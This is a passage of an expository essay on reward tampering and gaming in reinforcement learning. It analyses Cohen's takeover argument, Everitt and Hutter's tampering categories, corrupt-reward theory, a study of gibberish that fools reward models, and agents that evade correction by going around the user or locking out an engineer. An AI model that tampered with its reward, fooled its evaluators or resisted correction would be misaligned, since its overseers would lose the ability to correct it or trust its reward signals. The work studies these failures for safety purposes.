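Cohen gives chess as an example of the third assumption failing. For a program that has only encountered chessboards, "winning is rewarded" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on Earth, and a computer records whether I won". The program would have no reason to consider the second hypothesis, and it is hard to see how it could test it by playing chess. Cohen expects the assumption to hold for agents that do useful work in the real world, because they already need a detailed model of cameras and computers, and the proximal model then adds little complexity.

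One of the interviewers suggested training the bias in by having the designers hold up pieces of paper themselves and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the button would become part of the signal. The proximal model would predict that reward equals the number in the image unless someone presses the button, and it would fit the data as well as before. Enough such corrections might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen said he would like people to investigate this.

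The most serious dispute is over the first assumption. Critics deny that an agent trained with reward will necessarily try to get reward. A commenter on Cohen's essay describes a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen responds with an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the early plays to test what earns reward and the later ones to exploit what it has learned. He argues that such an agent would at least consider the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works.

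The video games show that some tasks require an agent to investigate where its reward comes from, but not that it will extend the investigation from the rules of the game to the camera pointed at the screen. An agent could treat reward as evidence about what its task is, and a forged reward as worthless evidence. Cohen replies that success measured by reward amounts to reward, but that assumes the agent keeps the same measure after it discovers that success and reward can differ. His argument is much stronger for an agent that explicitly plans to maximise predicted reward, as Everitt and Hutter's agents do, than for a trained network whose aims nobody specified.

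A further argument is also needed to get from running the experiment to taking over the world, which Cohen says would be the best way to maximise reward on the proximal model. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) likewise describes an incentive to gain arbitrary power to intervene in the provision of reward. One commenter on the essay accepted that advanced agents may intervene but couldn't see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. Cohen's case depends on an agent with a very long horizon and no built-in aversion to effort. Such an agent would find almost any amount of work worthwhile, including defending against comets, if it cut the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

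An interviewer asked why an agent able to do all this wouldn't just edit its own code. Cohen replied that under the model in which reward equals the number in the camera's image, changing the code would not raise that number. He also mentions a model in which reward equals the number sent down a wire after the software has read the digits, and another in which it equals the value in a memory cell. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which draws on the 2022 paper, likewise places the computer that stores the reward inside the agent's environment. All these models fit the same past rewards, but they lead to different interventions. An agent that settles on the image model will falsify the reward function's input, while one that settles on the memory cell model will overwrite its output.

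## Where the line between the two runs

A robot that gets full marks for a dirty floor may have changed its scoring program, falsified the program's input, or exploited a flaw in the unaltered program. The reward can be the same in all three cases, but the definitions suggest that we can tell them apart by giving the current program accurate information about the floor and checking the score.

### Feeding the program the truth

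Suppose three scraps lie on the office floor, so the intended reward is −3, but the robot has received a higher reward. An engineer photographs the floor with a working camera and runs the scoring program, in its current state, on the photograph.

If the program returns −3, it scores the floor correctly, and the robot's reward was too high because the program had received a different input. If the robot caused this by pushing the camera outside its intended range, it tampered with the reward function's input.

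If the program returns any other number, the fault is in the program. The robot tampered with the reward function if it caused the fault by breaking an intended-RF condition, for instance by editing the code or locking out the person who would have corrected it. Otherwise, the designer wrote a bad program and the robot gamed it.

In the notation of the formal models, let Θ^O_ok be an observation parameter inside the intended range. The engineer calculates

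R(O(S_t; Θ^O_ok); Θ^R_t)

and compares the result with the intended reward. The formula keeps the current reward parameter Θ^R_t, whatever the robot has done to it, but replaces the current observation parameter. The replacement is needed because the program takes a string of bits, and nobody can hand it the floor itself. "The true facts" are therefore the bits that a properly working channel would have delivered.

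One photograph isn't always enough to reveal a fault in the program. If the robot has edited the program to return 0 for every picture, it will still give the right answer when the floor is bare, so the engineer should also try pictures of other floors. Finding a fault in the program doesn't rule out one in the camera, since the robot may have tampered with both. The test also doesn't show who caused a fault, so the engineer still needs a record of what the robot did.

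### Photographs, drivers and registers

The photograph taped over the lens is easy to classify as reward-input tampering. When the program is given an image from a working camera, which shows three scraps, it returns −3 as it should. The robot's own camera had sent it a picture of a bare floor, so the fault was in the input.

Now suppose the robot stands the photograph in the middle of the room, where it hides the scraps from the camera. The camera sends an accurate picture of a room with a photograph in it. But if a visitor dropped a fourth scrap behind the photograph, the picture wouldn't change, so the robot has created a blind spot. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the designer expected the robot to move things around in front of the camera.

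Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report includes an example that is harder to classify, inspired by altered Stop signs that researchers designed to fool self-driving cars. A factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function register the task as done. The report classes this as corruption of the observation. But if the tape hides nothing, the camera accurately shows both the unfinished work and the tape, and the reward function misinterprets the image, which makes the case closer to gaming.

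An edit to code can be reward-input tampering. For example, a robot could patch its camera driver, the software that turns the sensor's signal into a picture, to delete scraps from every frame. The standard example of reward function tampering also involves editing code, but here the scoring program still returns −3 for a true picture, so the robot has tampered with the input. The 2018 report likewise classifies manipulation of a sensor's hardware or software as corruption of the observation. If the manufacturer had shipped the driver and the scoring code as a single program that takes the raw sensor signal, the same patch would be reward function tampering, because that program would now return 0 for a true signal.

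If the robot overwrites the reward register, the place in memory that holds the reward, a test that checks only the scoring code's output will miss it. Given a true picture, the code returns −3, but the robot receives 100. The engineer therefore has to follow the calculation through to the number the robot receives. Because a true picture then produces a reward of 100, this counts as reward function tampering in the broad sense that Everitt and Hutter adopt.

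### A lookup table

Many programs read some of their instructions from a separate file. Suppose the office program looks up the penalty for each kind of object in a table, with −1 for paper and −2 for a coffee cup, and the robot changes every entry to +1. This changes Θ^R, even though the code is intact and the table could be seen as just more information that the program receives. The table contains no information about the floor. It sets the value of what is on the floor, just as the two parameter tiles set the value of rocks and diamonds in the gridworld.

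Another table might hold a map of the office, which the program uses to work out which corner a picture shows. Falsifying the map gives the program wrong information about the world, so it counts as reward-input tampering.

One way to classify a table is by what would make its entries out of date. The designer would have to revise the penalties if she changed her mind about coffee cups, even if nothing in the office had moved. Moving a wall would require her to revise the map, even if the task stayed the same. Some tables would not fit neatly into either group. For example, a list of objects that count as rubbish might need revision because the staff wanted something different or because a new kind of packaging had arrived.

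### A human judge

When a person assigns the reward directly, the same brain takes in the evidence and evaluates it. A natural way to apply the test is still to tell her what really happened and ask her to score it again.

In a 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that hacks its judge's news feed and inserts stories about how great it has made the world. If the judge withdraws her approval when she learns the truth, the agent falsified her input. They also imagine an agent that gives its judge unlimited access to a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything. She would still approve after hearing the truth, so the agent has changed the reward function.

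False memories are harder to classify. In the report's example, an AI plants memories of good deeds it never did, and the report groups this with the drug as a way of influencing the human. But if the judge accepts a correction, the memory worked like a falsified record, and the input was corrupted. If she trusts her memory over anything people tell her, she will misjudge even a true account, which looks more like a changed function. The report notes that its model could have represented memory separately.

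In another of its scenarios, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever he gives less than the maximum reward. The owner knows what is happening, and his values haven't changed. The report calls this misspecification, because a person who gives in to threats is an unreliable measure of his own interests. The threat also counts as gaming under the test, although it is plainly worse than some kinds of tampering, because the categories describe how the agent got its reward and not how much harm it did.

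### Gibberish with a high score

In practice, gaming a learned reward model can look like input tampering. A reward model is a neural network, usually trained on human preferences, that scores a chatbot's answers. Developers use it as the reward function when they train the chatbot further.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward models score highly. The search found long jumbles of code-like terms and fragments from several languages. One reward model, which had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48, while gibberish from two versions of the search averaged 33.64 and 43.78. In the first version, 97.6% of the texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and in the second, all of them did. In both versions, a second reward model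 gave the gibberish the higher score more than 92% of the time.

The search never altered the reward models, and they received exactly the text it had produced. They scored that text wrongly, so this is gaming. The gibberish is an accurate input because the task is to write a good answer, and the text is the answer being judged, not a misleading report of some other answer.

Strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, averaged −3.42 on the top-ranked model and never beat GPT-5's answers. The model therefore doesn't reward all unfamiliar text, and the search had to find particular weaknesses. Some were so specific that, in one version, cutting texts from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7.

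### Faults that were already in the channel

The test doesn't settle cases where the program would score the true facts correctly but receives false ones, even though the agent altered nothing. The self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver is an example, since the bug existed before the car found it. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter list this bug as a misspecified observation function, separately from cases in which the agent corrupts its observations. In their later paper, they describe it in almost the same words but list it as RF-input tampering.

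The difference arises because the two works use different questions. In the 2018 report's method, the analyst draws a causal graph and examines each node. For each function, the analyst asks whether it could have been wrong or misled from the start, and whether the agent or something else could modify it. For each signal, the analyst asks whether it could mislead and whether something could inappropriately modify it. By these criteria, the receiver was faulty from the start, and the car exploited the fault much as a gaming agent exploits a faulty reward function.

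The later definition instead depends on how the reading relates to the car's position. While the bug is active, moving the car a short distance wouldn't change the reported position in the normal way. The relation has left its intended range, and the car caused this by triggering the bug. The earlier definition is useful to a manufacturer deciding what to repair, because the receiver is defective whether or not any agent exploits it. The later one is more useful for predicting behaviour, because the car has the same motive to trigger an existing bug as to create a new one.

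A vacuum cleaner can also collect unearned reward by pointing its sensors at the clean parts of a room. The 2018 report calls its observations misleading but unmodified. If the designer intended the sensors to turn, this is gaming, because the relation between the dirt and the sensors' picture is still in its normal range. The fault then lies with a program that treats "no dirt in view" as "no dirt in the room".

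### Is input tampering a variety of gaming?

Everitt and Hutter are inconsistent about how gaming relates to tampering. They separate the two at the start of their paper. In the 2019 wording, an agent that exploits a misspecification in the process computing reward is gaming it, and an agent that modifies the process is tampering with it. But in Section 4 of the final version, they call RF-input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". Taken literally, these statements conflict, because RF-input tampering can't be a kind of both if tampering excludes gaming.

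The opening and Section 4 are consistent if "gaming" has a different scope in each. The opening is about the whole reward process, including the camera. A robot that tapes over the camera's lens has modified this process, so it has tampered. Section 4 is about the reward function alone. The robot has gamed that function, because it left the function unmodified and got high reward by bringing about an input that the function scores too generously.

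The paper never states this change of scope, but Section 4 supports this reading. It describes gaming as something an agent does to a misspecified reward function. It also says that not all gaming is RF-input tampering, because an agent can visit states that the function overvalues without affecting the relation between the world and the input. On this reading, RF-input tampering is the part of function-level gaming in which the agent also affects that relation.

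The word "misspecified" can still be a poor fit. If a photograph of a bare floor produces exactly the same bits as a real bare floor, no program that receives only the latest picture can tell them apart, so the programmer couldn't have fixed the problem with better code. The word fits better if the program could have used more information, such as a record of the robot applying the tape.

The narrower sense of gaming, in which the agent alters no part of the reward process, is more useful in practice. The wider sense would cover both the jumbled text and the taped lens, even though the reward model received the text exactly as written, while the tape kept any image of the floor from reaching the office program.

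### One function or two?

A more basic objection is that the line depends entirely on where someone chooses to divide the chain. Substituting the observation into the reward formula gives

R_t = R(O(S_t; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t).

Composing the observation function with the reward function gives one function of the state, F(S_t; Θ_t), whose parameter Θ_t consists of Θ^O_t and Θ^R_t. Taping the lens and editing the program both change Θ_t. If F is called "the reward function", every case of RF-input tampering becomes reward function tampering.

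The line can also be drawn later in the process. The office program counts the scraps in a picture and then makes the count negative. If the counting code were treated as part of the sensor, and only the minus sign as the reward function, sabotaging the counter would be RF-input tampering. If the reward function only passed on the number it received, all tampering before that step would be input tampering.

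Watching how rewards depend on the floor would not distinguish the two kinds of tampering either. Suppose one robot edits its program to return 0 for every picture, and another tapes a photograph of a bare floor over its lens. Both now receive 0 whatever is on the floor, so F, the function from floor to reward, is the same for both.

Everitt and Hutter concede much of this for reward function tampering. They say it "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process) unless someone interprets part of the MDP as a reward function. The gridworld's rules don't mark the parameter tiles as part of a reward function, so without that interpretation the tiles are just squares that change how much later states are worth.

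The boundary at the other end of the channel, between state and observation, also depends on interpretation. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) call it a difficult modelling choice in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, and loosely treat observations as the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2018) mention a stricter alternative, in which the state is the position of every atom in the universe and the observation describes which part the agent sees. The photograph on the lens would then be part of the state.

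The objection shows that the line depends on how someone describes the environment, but it can still be meaningful once they have chosen a description. If the designer draws the boundary at the bits entering the scoring program, an engineer can record those bits and check whether they match the actual state of the floor.

The two robots with the same F also respond differently to repairs. Restoring the original program from a backup lowers the first robot's reward to −3 but leaves the second robot's at 0. Removing the photograph lowers only the second robot's reward. F gives the reward each floor would produce now, but not the reward it would produce if someone replaced one component. Merging the two functions therefore discards information that a designer needs. A causal influence diagram can represent such replacements if the observation has its own node.

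Some boundaries are also better than others. A program's input is a good boundary because engineers can replace the parts on either side separately and can query the program much more easily than the camera. A boundary halfway through the counting code has neither advantage. It is hard to find a good boundary in a human judge, so the distinction is less useful there. One drug might blur her vision and another might make her content, but both act on her nervous system, and it isn't obvious where perception ends and evaluation begins.

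### One corruption function for everything

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* manages without the line. Its model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, applies a single corruption function C_s to the true reward Ṙ(s) to give the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The same C covers very different failures. In a real boat-racing game, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Another agent hijacks its reward channel. In each case, C_s gives a high value in states whose true reward is low. In the shower, C_s(r) = 1 for every true reward r.

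The paper's main negative result, a "no free lunch" theorem, is that an agent can't learn the true reward without some assumption about the corruption. To see how the proof works, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes.

| | Observed | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

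In world A, the shower reward is corrupt and the cake reward is genuine. In world B, it is the other way round. The robot gets the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. But the true rewards in each row add up to 1, so it loses in one world whatever it gains in the other. Always baking is best in A and falls 0.8 per step short of the best policy in B. Always showering does the reverse. Dividing the time equally falls 0.4 per step short in both, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

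The proof constructs such a pair for any environment by replacing each true reward Ṙ(s) with 1 − Ṙ(s) and adjusting C so that the observed rewards stay the same. Any policy's worst-case shortfall is then at least half the largest possible. This extends the composition objection. When camera and program are merged, we can't tell which component is at fault, and from observed rewards alone we can't even tell whether there is a fault. Connecting observed reward to the task requires an outside assumption, and Everitt and Hutter use the intended-RF conditions for this.

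Suppose the designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption and can limit how many of the others are corrupt, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. The paper proves that even under these fairly generous assumptions, in some environments an agent misses almost all the true reward it could have earned, even if it tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. Its average shortfall per step approaches 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles in the state with the best observed reward, which may be corrupt.

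The remedy that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* considers most promising doesn't depend on which component failed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt state's inflated reward against. If the agent can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example from a person's careful evaluation, it may discover that the reward it observes there is too high. This can work in principle whether the shower short-circuits the sensor or corrupts the program.

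A single corruption function is therefore suited to studying whether an agent can learn the true reward, but less suited to studying which motives a redesign removes. A redesign may remove the agent's motive to edit the program without removing its motive to cover the lens with tape.

### Other ways of dividing the cases

Majha and colleagues divide the cases more finely than Everitt and Hutter's later paper does. They list six things an agent might corrupt: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation signal, the mapping that produces observations, the agent's belief about the world, and the procedure that updates that belief. The last two become targets if reward depends on belief.

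In their diagrams, the agent's motive to falsify observations depends on how the designer connects the parts. The agent has a motive if the reward function uses the observation, but not if the state determines reward directly. Their experiments used gridworlds with sides of 7 to 20 squares and added a special tile that, in different versions, replaced the reward, the reward function, the observations or the observation mapping. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, but those with less computing power sometimes missed it. The results confirm that all four kinds of corruption can attract a reward maximiser, although a tile is a much easier target than a real camera or program.

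Their definition of wireheading is broader than tampering. An agent wireheads if it acts on anything in the diagram other than the state. They acknowledge that this may include desirable behaviour, such as improving how it collects data. A robot that wiped dust from its lens would count as wireheading. Everitt and Hutter avoid this result by asking whether the change goes outside the intended range.

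Majha and colleagues also conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming (their term for exploiting flaws in the design of the reward function) are the only ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's. The GPS bug doesn't fit easily into either category, because the car needn't modify its receiver and the flaw isn't in its reward function. The conjecture also seems to assume that the agent's goal is its reward, which may not be true of a trained network.

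*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an online forum post, reserves "wireheading" for direct interference with the reward signal. The table compares how five frameworks classify four ways of getting unearned reward.

| Framework | Rewriting the program | Overwriting the reward | Falsifying the input | Exploiting a bad program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and Hutter, later paper | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | RF-input tampering | Reward gaming |
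| Everitt and Hutter, 2018 report | Reward function corruption | Reward corruption | Observation corruption | Reward function misspecification |
| Majha and colleagues | Wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading | Specification gaming |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Reward function input tampering | Specification gaming |
| *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* | Corruption | Corruption | Corruption | Corruption |

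Some papers use the same terms less precisely. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* calls wireheading a subset of reward hacking that is specific to the observation channel, although its definition is broader. This channel may be the one through which the agent observes its reward, in which case the phrase has little to do with the input to the reward function. The distinction doesn't matter to the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which covers any intervention between the world and the agent's reward.

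A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* suggested treating the three kinds of interference as one problem because one design would solve them all. For example, an agent that judged its plans by how much trash they would leave lying around would have no reason to break its camera or edit its values. Another commenter replied that an agent's current values might favour tampering. The first argument also assumes that the agent's values concern trash itself rather than pictures of trash, and ensuring this is the hard part of preventing input tampering.

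A better reason to keep the categories apart, given in the post, is that they arise under different conditions. An agent can tamper with its reward function only if that function is part of the world it acts in. Input tampering requires only that the reward function receives incomplete information about the world. The box-pushing agent in the *MONA* gridworld could not reach the code that computed its reward, but it could push a box in front of the camera.

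## Judging the future by the present reward function

A robot that edits its scoring program to return 100 gains from this only because the edited program scores the floor from then on. A robot that judged every plan by its present program would see no gain. It would predict that three scraps will still be on the floor after the edit, and its present program scores such a floor at −3. Picking up the scraps would lead to a floor that scores 0, so the robot would have no reason to edit the program, though it still could.

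Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF optimisation, and it is their main remedy for reward function tampering. When a standard agent chooses its action at time k, it maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ^R_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ^R_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ^R_m),

where m is the last step of the episode. Each state counts for whatever the function in force at that moment will give. A current-RF agent maximises

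R(S_{k+1}; Θ^R_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ^R_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ^R_k).

Only the time index on Θ^R differs. In the influence diagram, the arrows into the first agent's rewards now come from Θ^R_1 instead of Θ^R_2 or Θ^R_3. The agent might do better by its own measure if Θ^R_1 gave higher rewards, but its first action comes after Θ^R_1 and can't affect it.

Sometimes a designer would prefer the agent to keep optimising the reward function it started with. The agent can do this only by remembering that function, so in practice it optimises its current memory of it, and Everitt and Hutter point out that the analysis is then much the same. Neither version stops the robot from taping a photograph of a bare floor over its lens, because the present program assigns that image the maximum reward.

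### Programs that rewrite themselves

Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to work on machines that can change their own goals. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It runs an ordinary problem-solver alongside a searcher that looks for useful rewrites and for proofs that they are useful. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

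u(switch now) > u(do not switch now),

where u is its present utility function, the formal statement of its goal. Not switching includes continuing to search, so the machine also passes over a rewrite if waiting for a better one has higher expected utility.

The utility function is part of the code the machine can rewrite, and the same test applies to it. Schmidhuber says the machine may adopt new values only if they are provably better according to the old ones. A machine whose goal was to prove theorems would have no reason to adopt a utility function that gave the highest score for doing nothing, because it would then prove fewer theorems.

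Using the present utility function to judge the future helps only if that function evaluates the world rather than adding up whatever rewards arrive. Schmidhuber's standard example of a utility function, u, is the expected sum of the rewards the machine receives over the rest of its life. If the machine could raise those incoming numbers, doing so would be an improvement under its present u, and it wouldn't need to rewrite u. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and in which the machine may delete most of its own software.

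Everitt and Hutter also credit Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey considered agents that maximise a function of their whole history of observations and actions. Such an agent applies the function to the histories it predicts, so it doesn't have to predict what reward an external process will send it.

### Query access

A standard agent learns how much reward a state gives by visiting it. If it tampers with the program and then receives 100, it learns that the tampered state is worth 100, and it cannot learn from its experience what the old program would have given. A current-RF agent has to know this, even for states it has never visited. It therefore needs query access, the ability to find out what the present reward function would give for any input without bringing that input about.

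When the reward function is a program, the designer can let the agent run it on predicted states. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the designer gives the agent the reward formula and tells it which tiles hold the parameters. In the formal model, this means telling the agent how the full state divides into the proper state S_t and the parameter Θ^R_t. The agent needs the same division that the designer needed to define tampering.

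The agent's predictions also have to be in a form the reward function can score. If the office program scores camera pictures, it can score the predictions of a robot that plans by predicting camera pictures, but not those of a robot that plans with an internal code learned by a neural network. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the reward function on the agent's own representation, or defining it in terms of the agent's observations. They expect query access to be feasible in many applications, and note that it may speed up learning because the agent no longer has to discover the reward function by trial and error. Query access is harder to provide when a person gives the reward, since the designer would first have to build a model of that person's judgments.

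### A different aim at every step

A current-RF agent consults its reward function at each step, so if the function changes, the agent starts to pursue a different goal. Everitt and Hutter describe a gridworld agent whose function rewards both rocks and diamonds until time t and only diamonds afterwards. The agent may carry rocks to the goal area until t, then start removing them to make room for diamonds. Each decision is reasonable under the function in force at the time, but the whole sequence is wasteful under either function. Economists and decision theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent.

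It can help to think of the agent as a series of agents, one for each time step, each with its own reward function and control of a single action. Everitt and Hutter draw the influence diagram this way. In their notation, R^1_3 is the reward that the agent at time 1 assigns to S_3, the state at time 3. That agent cares about S_3, but the agent at time 2 chooses the action that leads there.

The behavior of the agent at time 1 then depends heavily on what it assumes about its successors. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) expects each successor to optimize whatever reward function that successor has at the time. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its successors would keep optimizing the present reward function. The 2019 version of the paper calls these agents TI-aware and TI-unaware.

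### Planning for the change

A TI-considering agent uses backward induction, working from the end of the episode to the present. It can't simply search for the best sequence of actions, because it doesn't control its later choices.

It begins with the last decision. For every possible combination of state and reward parameter, it finds the action that is best by that parameter. It then moves back one step. For each combination at this earlier step, it scores every action by the parameter in force then, on the assumption that the last decision will follow the rule it has just worked out. It repeats this until it reaches the present. The value of taking action a_k in state s_k with parameter θ_k is

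Q*(s_k, θ_k, a_k) = E[ R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k) | s_k, θ_k, a_k, π*_{k+1}, …, π*_m ].

The parameter θ_k does all the scoring, but each later policy π* chooses its actions by the parameter it finds when its turn comes.

In the gridworld with the user tile, suppose the parameters start reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and a ten-step episode leaves time to deliver only one object. The shortest route to the nearest rock crosses the user's tile, which restores the intended values. If the parameters stayed reversed, this route would put a rock in the goal area from the fifth step, for a total reward of 6. Going around the tile takes one step longer and gives 5.

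The TI-considering agent predicts that, once the parameters are restored, its successors will deliver the diamond, which will then be in the goal area from, say, the seventh step. Its present reward function gives −1 for each of those last four steps, a total of −4. So the agent goes around the user and delivers the rock. Even standing still for the whole episode would score 0, which is better by its present function than letting the user correct it.

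In the diagram, the motive follows the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R^1_3. The first action can affect the next reward function, which affects the next action, which affects a state that the first agent cares about. Everitt and Hutter connect this with Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents have a reason to preserve their reward functions. They also cite several later papers that verify the argument formally.

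A TI-considering robot would protect its program against power surges and against intruders who wanted to change it, which can be useful. But for the same reason it would lock out an engineer who had come to fix a bug, and locking the engineer out counts as reward function tampering. Judging the future by the present reward function removes the agent's motive to inflate its reward, but the agent still has a motive to tamper, which is most harmful when the present function is wrong.

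### Planning as if nothing would change

The TI-ignoring agent uses a simpler method that requires neither backward induction nor predictions of future reward parameters. It predicts the states each policy would lead to, scores each policy by the present reward function, and takes the first action of the best one. At the next step it plans again with whatever reward function it then has.

On the same board, this agent expects 6 from the shortest route and 5 from the detour, so it walks across the user's tile. The tile restores the parameters, and the agent makes a new plan and delivers the diamond. The intended function gives it 4 and the TI-considering agent −5.

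The table compares the two in longer episodes, with time to deliver everything and only a short detour around any tile.

| Starting parameters | Tile on the shortest route | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | User | Goes around it and delivers the rocks | Crosses it and delivers the diamond |
| Reversed | None | Delivers the rocks | Delivers the rocks |
| Correct | Rock parameter | Goes around it and delivers the diamond | Crosses it and then delivers the rocks as well |
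| Correct | None | Delivers the diamond | Delivers the diamond |

The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks out the user. If it starts with the wrong reward function and the user's tile is out of its way, it delivers the rocks.

Everitt and Hutter need two diagrams for this agent, one for the world and one for the agent's planning. In the world, the next action still depends on Θ^R_2. In the planning diagram, the agent chooses its next action to optimize Θ^R_1. Knowing Θ^R_2 wouldn't help with that choice, so the information link from Θ^R_2 to A_2 is irrelevant and can be removed. No path then leads from Θ^R_2 to any reward the agent is planning for, so influencing the next reward function isn't an instrumental goal. The planning diagram's assumption that the next action will optimize Θ^R_1 is false, however, so the designer has to be careful. An agent that learns how its later actions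 are chosen may learn the true diagram and become a TI-considering agent.

### Tolerating correction and helping with it

The 2019 paper distinguishes three properties a user might want in an agent whose objective may need correcting. It adapts them from work by Nate Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to cooperate with corrective intervention. First, the agent should have no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. Second, it should have an incentive to maintain the user's ability to do so, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. Third, it should avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user may later object to. An agent with only the first property is weakly corrigible, and one with all three is strongly corrigible.

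TI-ignoring agents are weakly corrigible, but for many reward functions they lack the other two properties. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. The agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function once they exist. It starts the process anyway, because its present function rewards every additional diamond. The user then corrects the agent without difficulty, but the process continues to make diamonds.

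The problem may be somewhat worse than indifference. The agent ignores how a new reward function would affect its own later actions, but it still predicts what people will do to the rest of the world. If it could choose between a diamond-making machine with an off switch and one without, it could foresee that the user would switch the first one off after a million diamonds. It would then have a reason to choose the machine without a switch, because that machine would make more diamonds. The user could still correct the agent's reward function afterward, but could not stop the machine.

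A TI-ignoring robot also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. If a power surge were about to scramble the scoring program, the robot wouldn't take any steps to prevent it, because it plans as if it will keep choosing actions that score well under the present program, whatever happens. Everitt and Hutter remark that an agent can both protect its reward function and remain open to correction only if it can recognise which changes come from the user.

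### Three assumptions

The argument that a TI-ignoring agent (one that ignores its own time-inconsistency) has no motive to influence its future reward function depends on three assumptions. Each rules out a path from Θ^R_2 to reward that would otherwise remain for such an agent.

The formal model assumes that the reward function is private. Without this assumption, there is an arrow from Θ^R_2 to S_3, meaning that the reward function can directly affect the next state. Suppose a trading partner reads the agent's code before accepting a contract and is offering ten diamonds. The diamonds score well under the agent's present reward function, and the agent can get them by rewriting that function. It has this incentive even if it ignores its own later choices, because the partner's response is part of the environment. Everitt and Hutter cite research on games between programs that can read one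 another's source code, in which changing one's reward function can be essential to making good contracts.

The next assumption is that the future reward function carries no information about state transitions, that is, about how the world responds to the agent's actions. It fails when a user's reaction reveals something the agent doesn't know. For example, a household robot's owner might raise the penalty for breakages whenever something fragile is behind a closed door. The robot can infer from the new penalty that it should open the door slowly, which would be useful even under the old function. The link from Θ^R_2 to A_2 is then relevant, and the robot has a reason to make the owner's reaction more informative, perhaps by provoking it. The robot therefore has a motive to influence the reward function, even though its aim is better information rather than a more generous function. A designer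 could remove this motive by having the agent plan as if its later actions would not use the function as evidence. Everitt and Hutter propose the same method for changes to an agent's predictive model.

The remaining assumption is that reward is state-based, meaning that the present function depends only on the proper state and not on the reward function in force at the time. A function that gave a reward of 1 for every step on which the program still contained a penalty for breakages would violate this assumption, and the agent would have a direct reason to keep that penalty in the program. A function that gave whatever number the future program will return would also violate it. An agent judging the future by that function would be a standard agent again, with all of its reasons to tamper. A Gödel machine that adds up incoming rewards has much the same weakness.

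The first two assumptions concern the environment, so a designer may not be able to guarantee them. Privacy in particular seems hard to maintain for an agent that many people deal with, because others can often infer its goals from its behaviour even if they can't read its code. The designer has more control over whether the function is state-based.

### The experiment with movable words

In a 2019 experiment, Everitt and colleagues used a board where words state the rules. A current-RF agent did better at collecting diamonds than the agent that tampered. It read the initial rule, moved towards the diamond and left the word "reward" alone.

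Everitt and colleagues used a model-free version of this agent, which learns directly how valuable each situation is instead of simulating futures with a model of the world and scoring them. It learned two value functions, V_rock for the number of rocks in the goal area and V_diamond for the number of diamonds. At each step, the current rule determined which one the agent maximised. It started with V_diamond, but if it pushed the word by accident, it switched to V_rock and began collecting rocks. Changing the rule couldn't by itself raise V_diamond, because V_diamond estimates a number of diamonds and pushing the word adds none to the board.

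This agent could push the word by accident, which suggests that it was TI-ignoring. A TI-considering agent would have taken care not to touch the word.

Two value functions were enough because the rules could reward only two things. An office program can be edited in too many ways to train a separate value function for each possible version. Everitt and colleagues expected that most model-based algorithms could be converted to current-RF optimisation relatively easily, but that model-free ones might be harder to convert. The experiment shows that the remedy works on a small board when the designer tells the agent which objects describe its reward. It doesn't test whether an agent could use query access well when the reward function is complicated and the agent's predictions are poor.

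### What common algorithms learn to ignore

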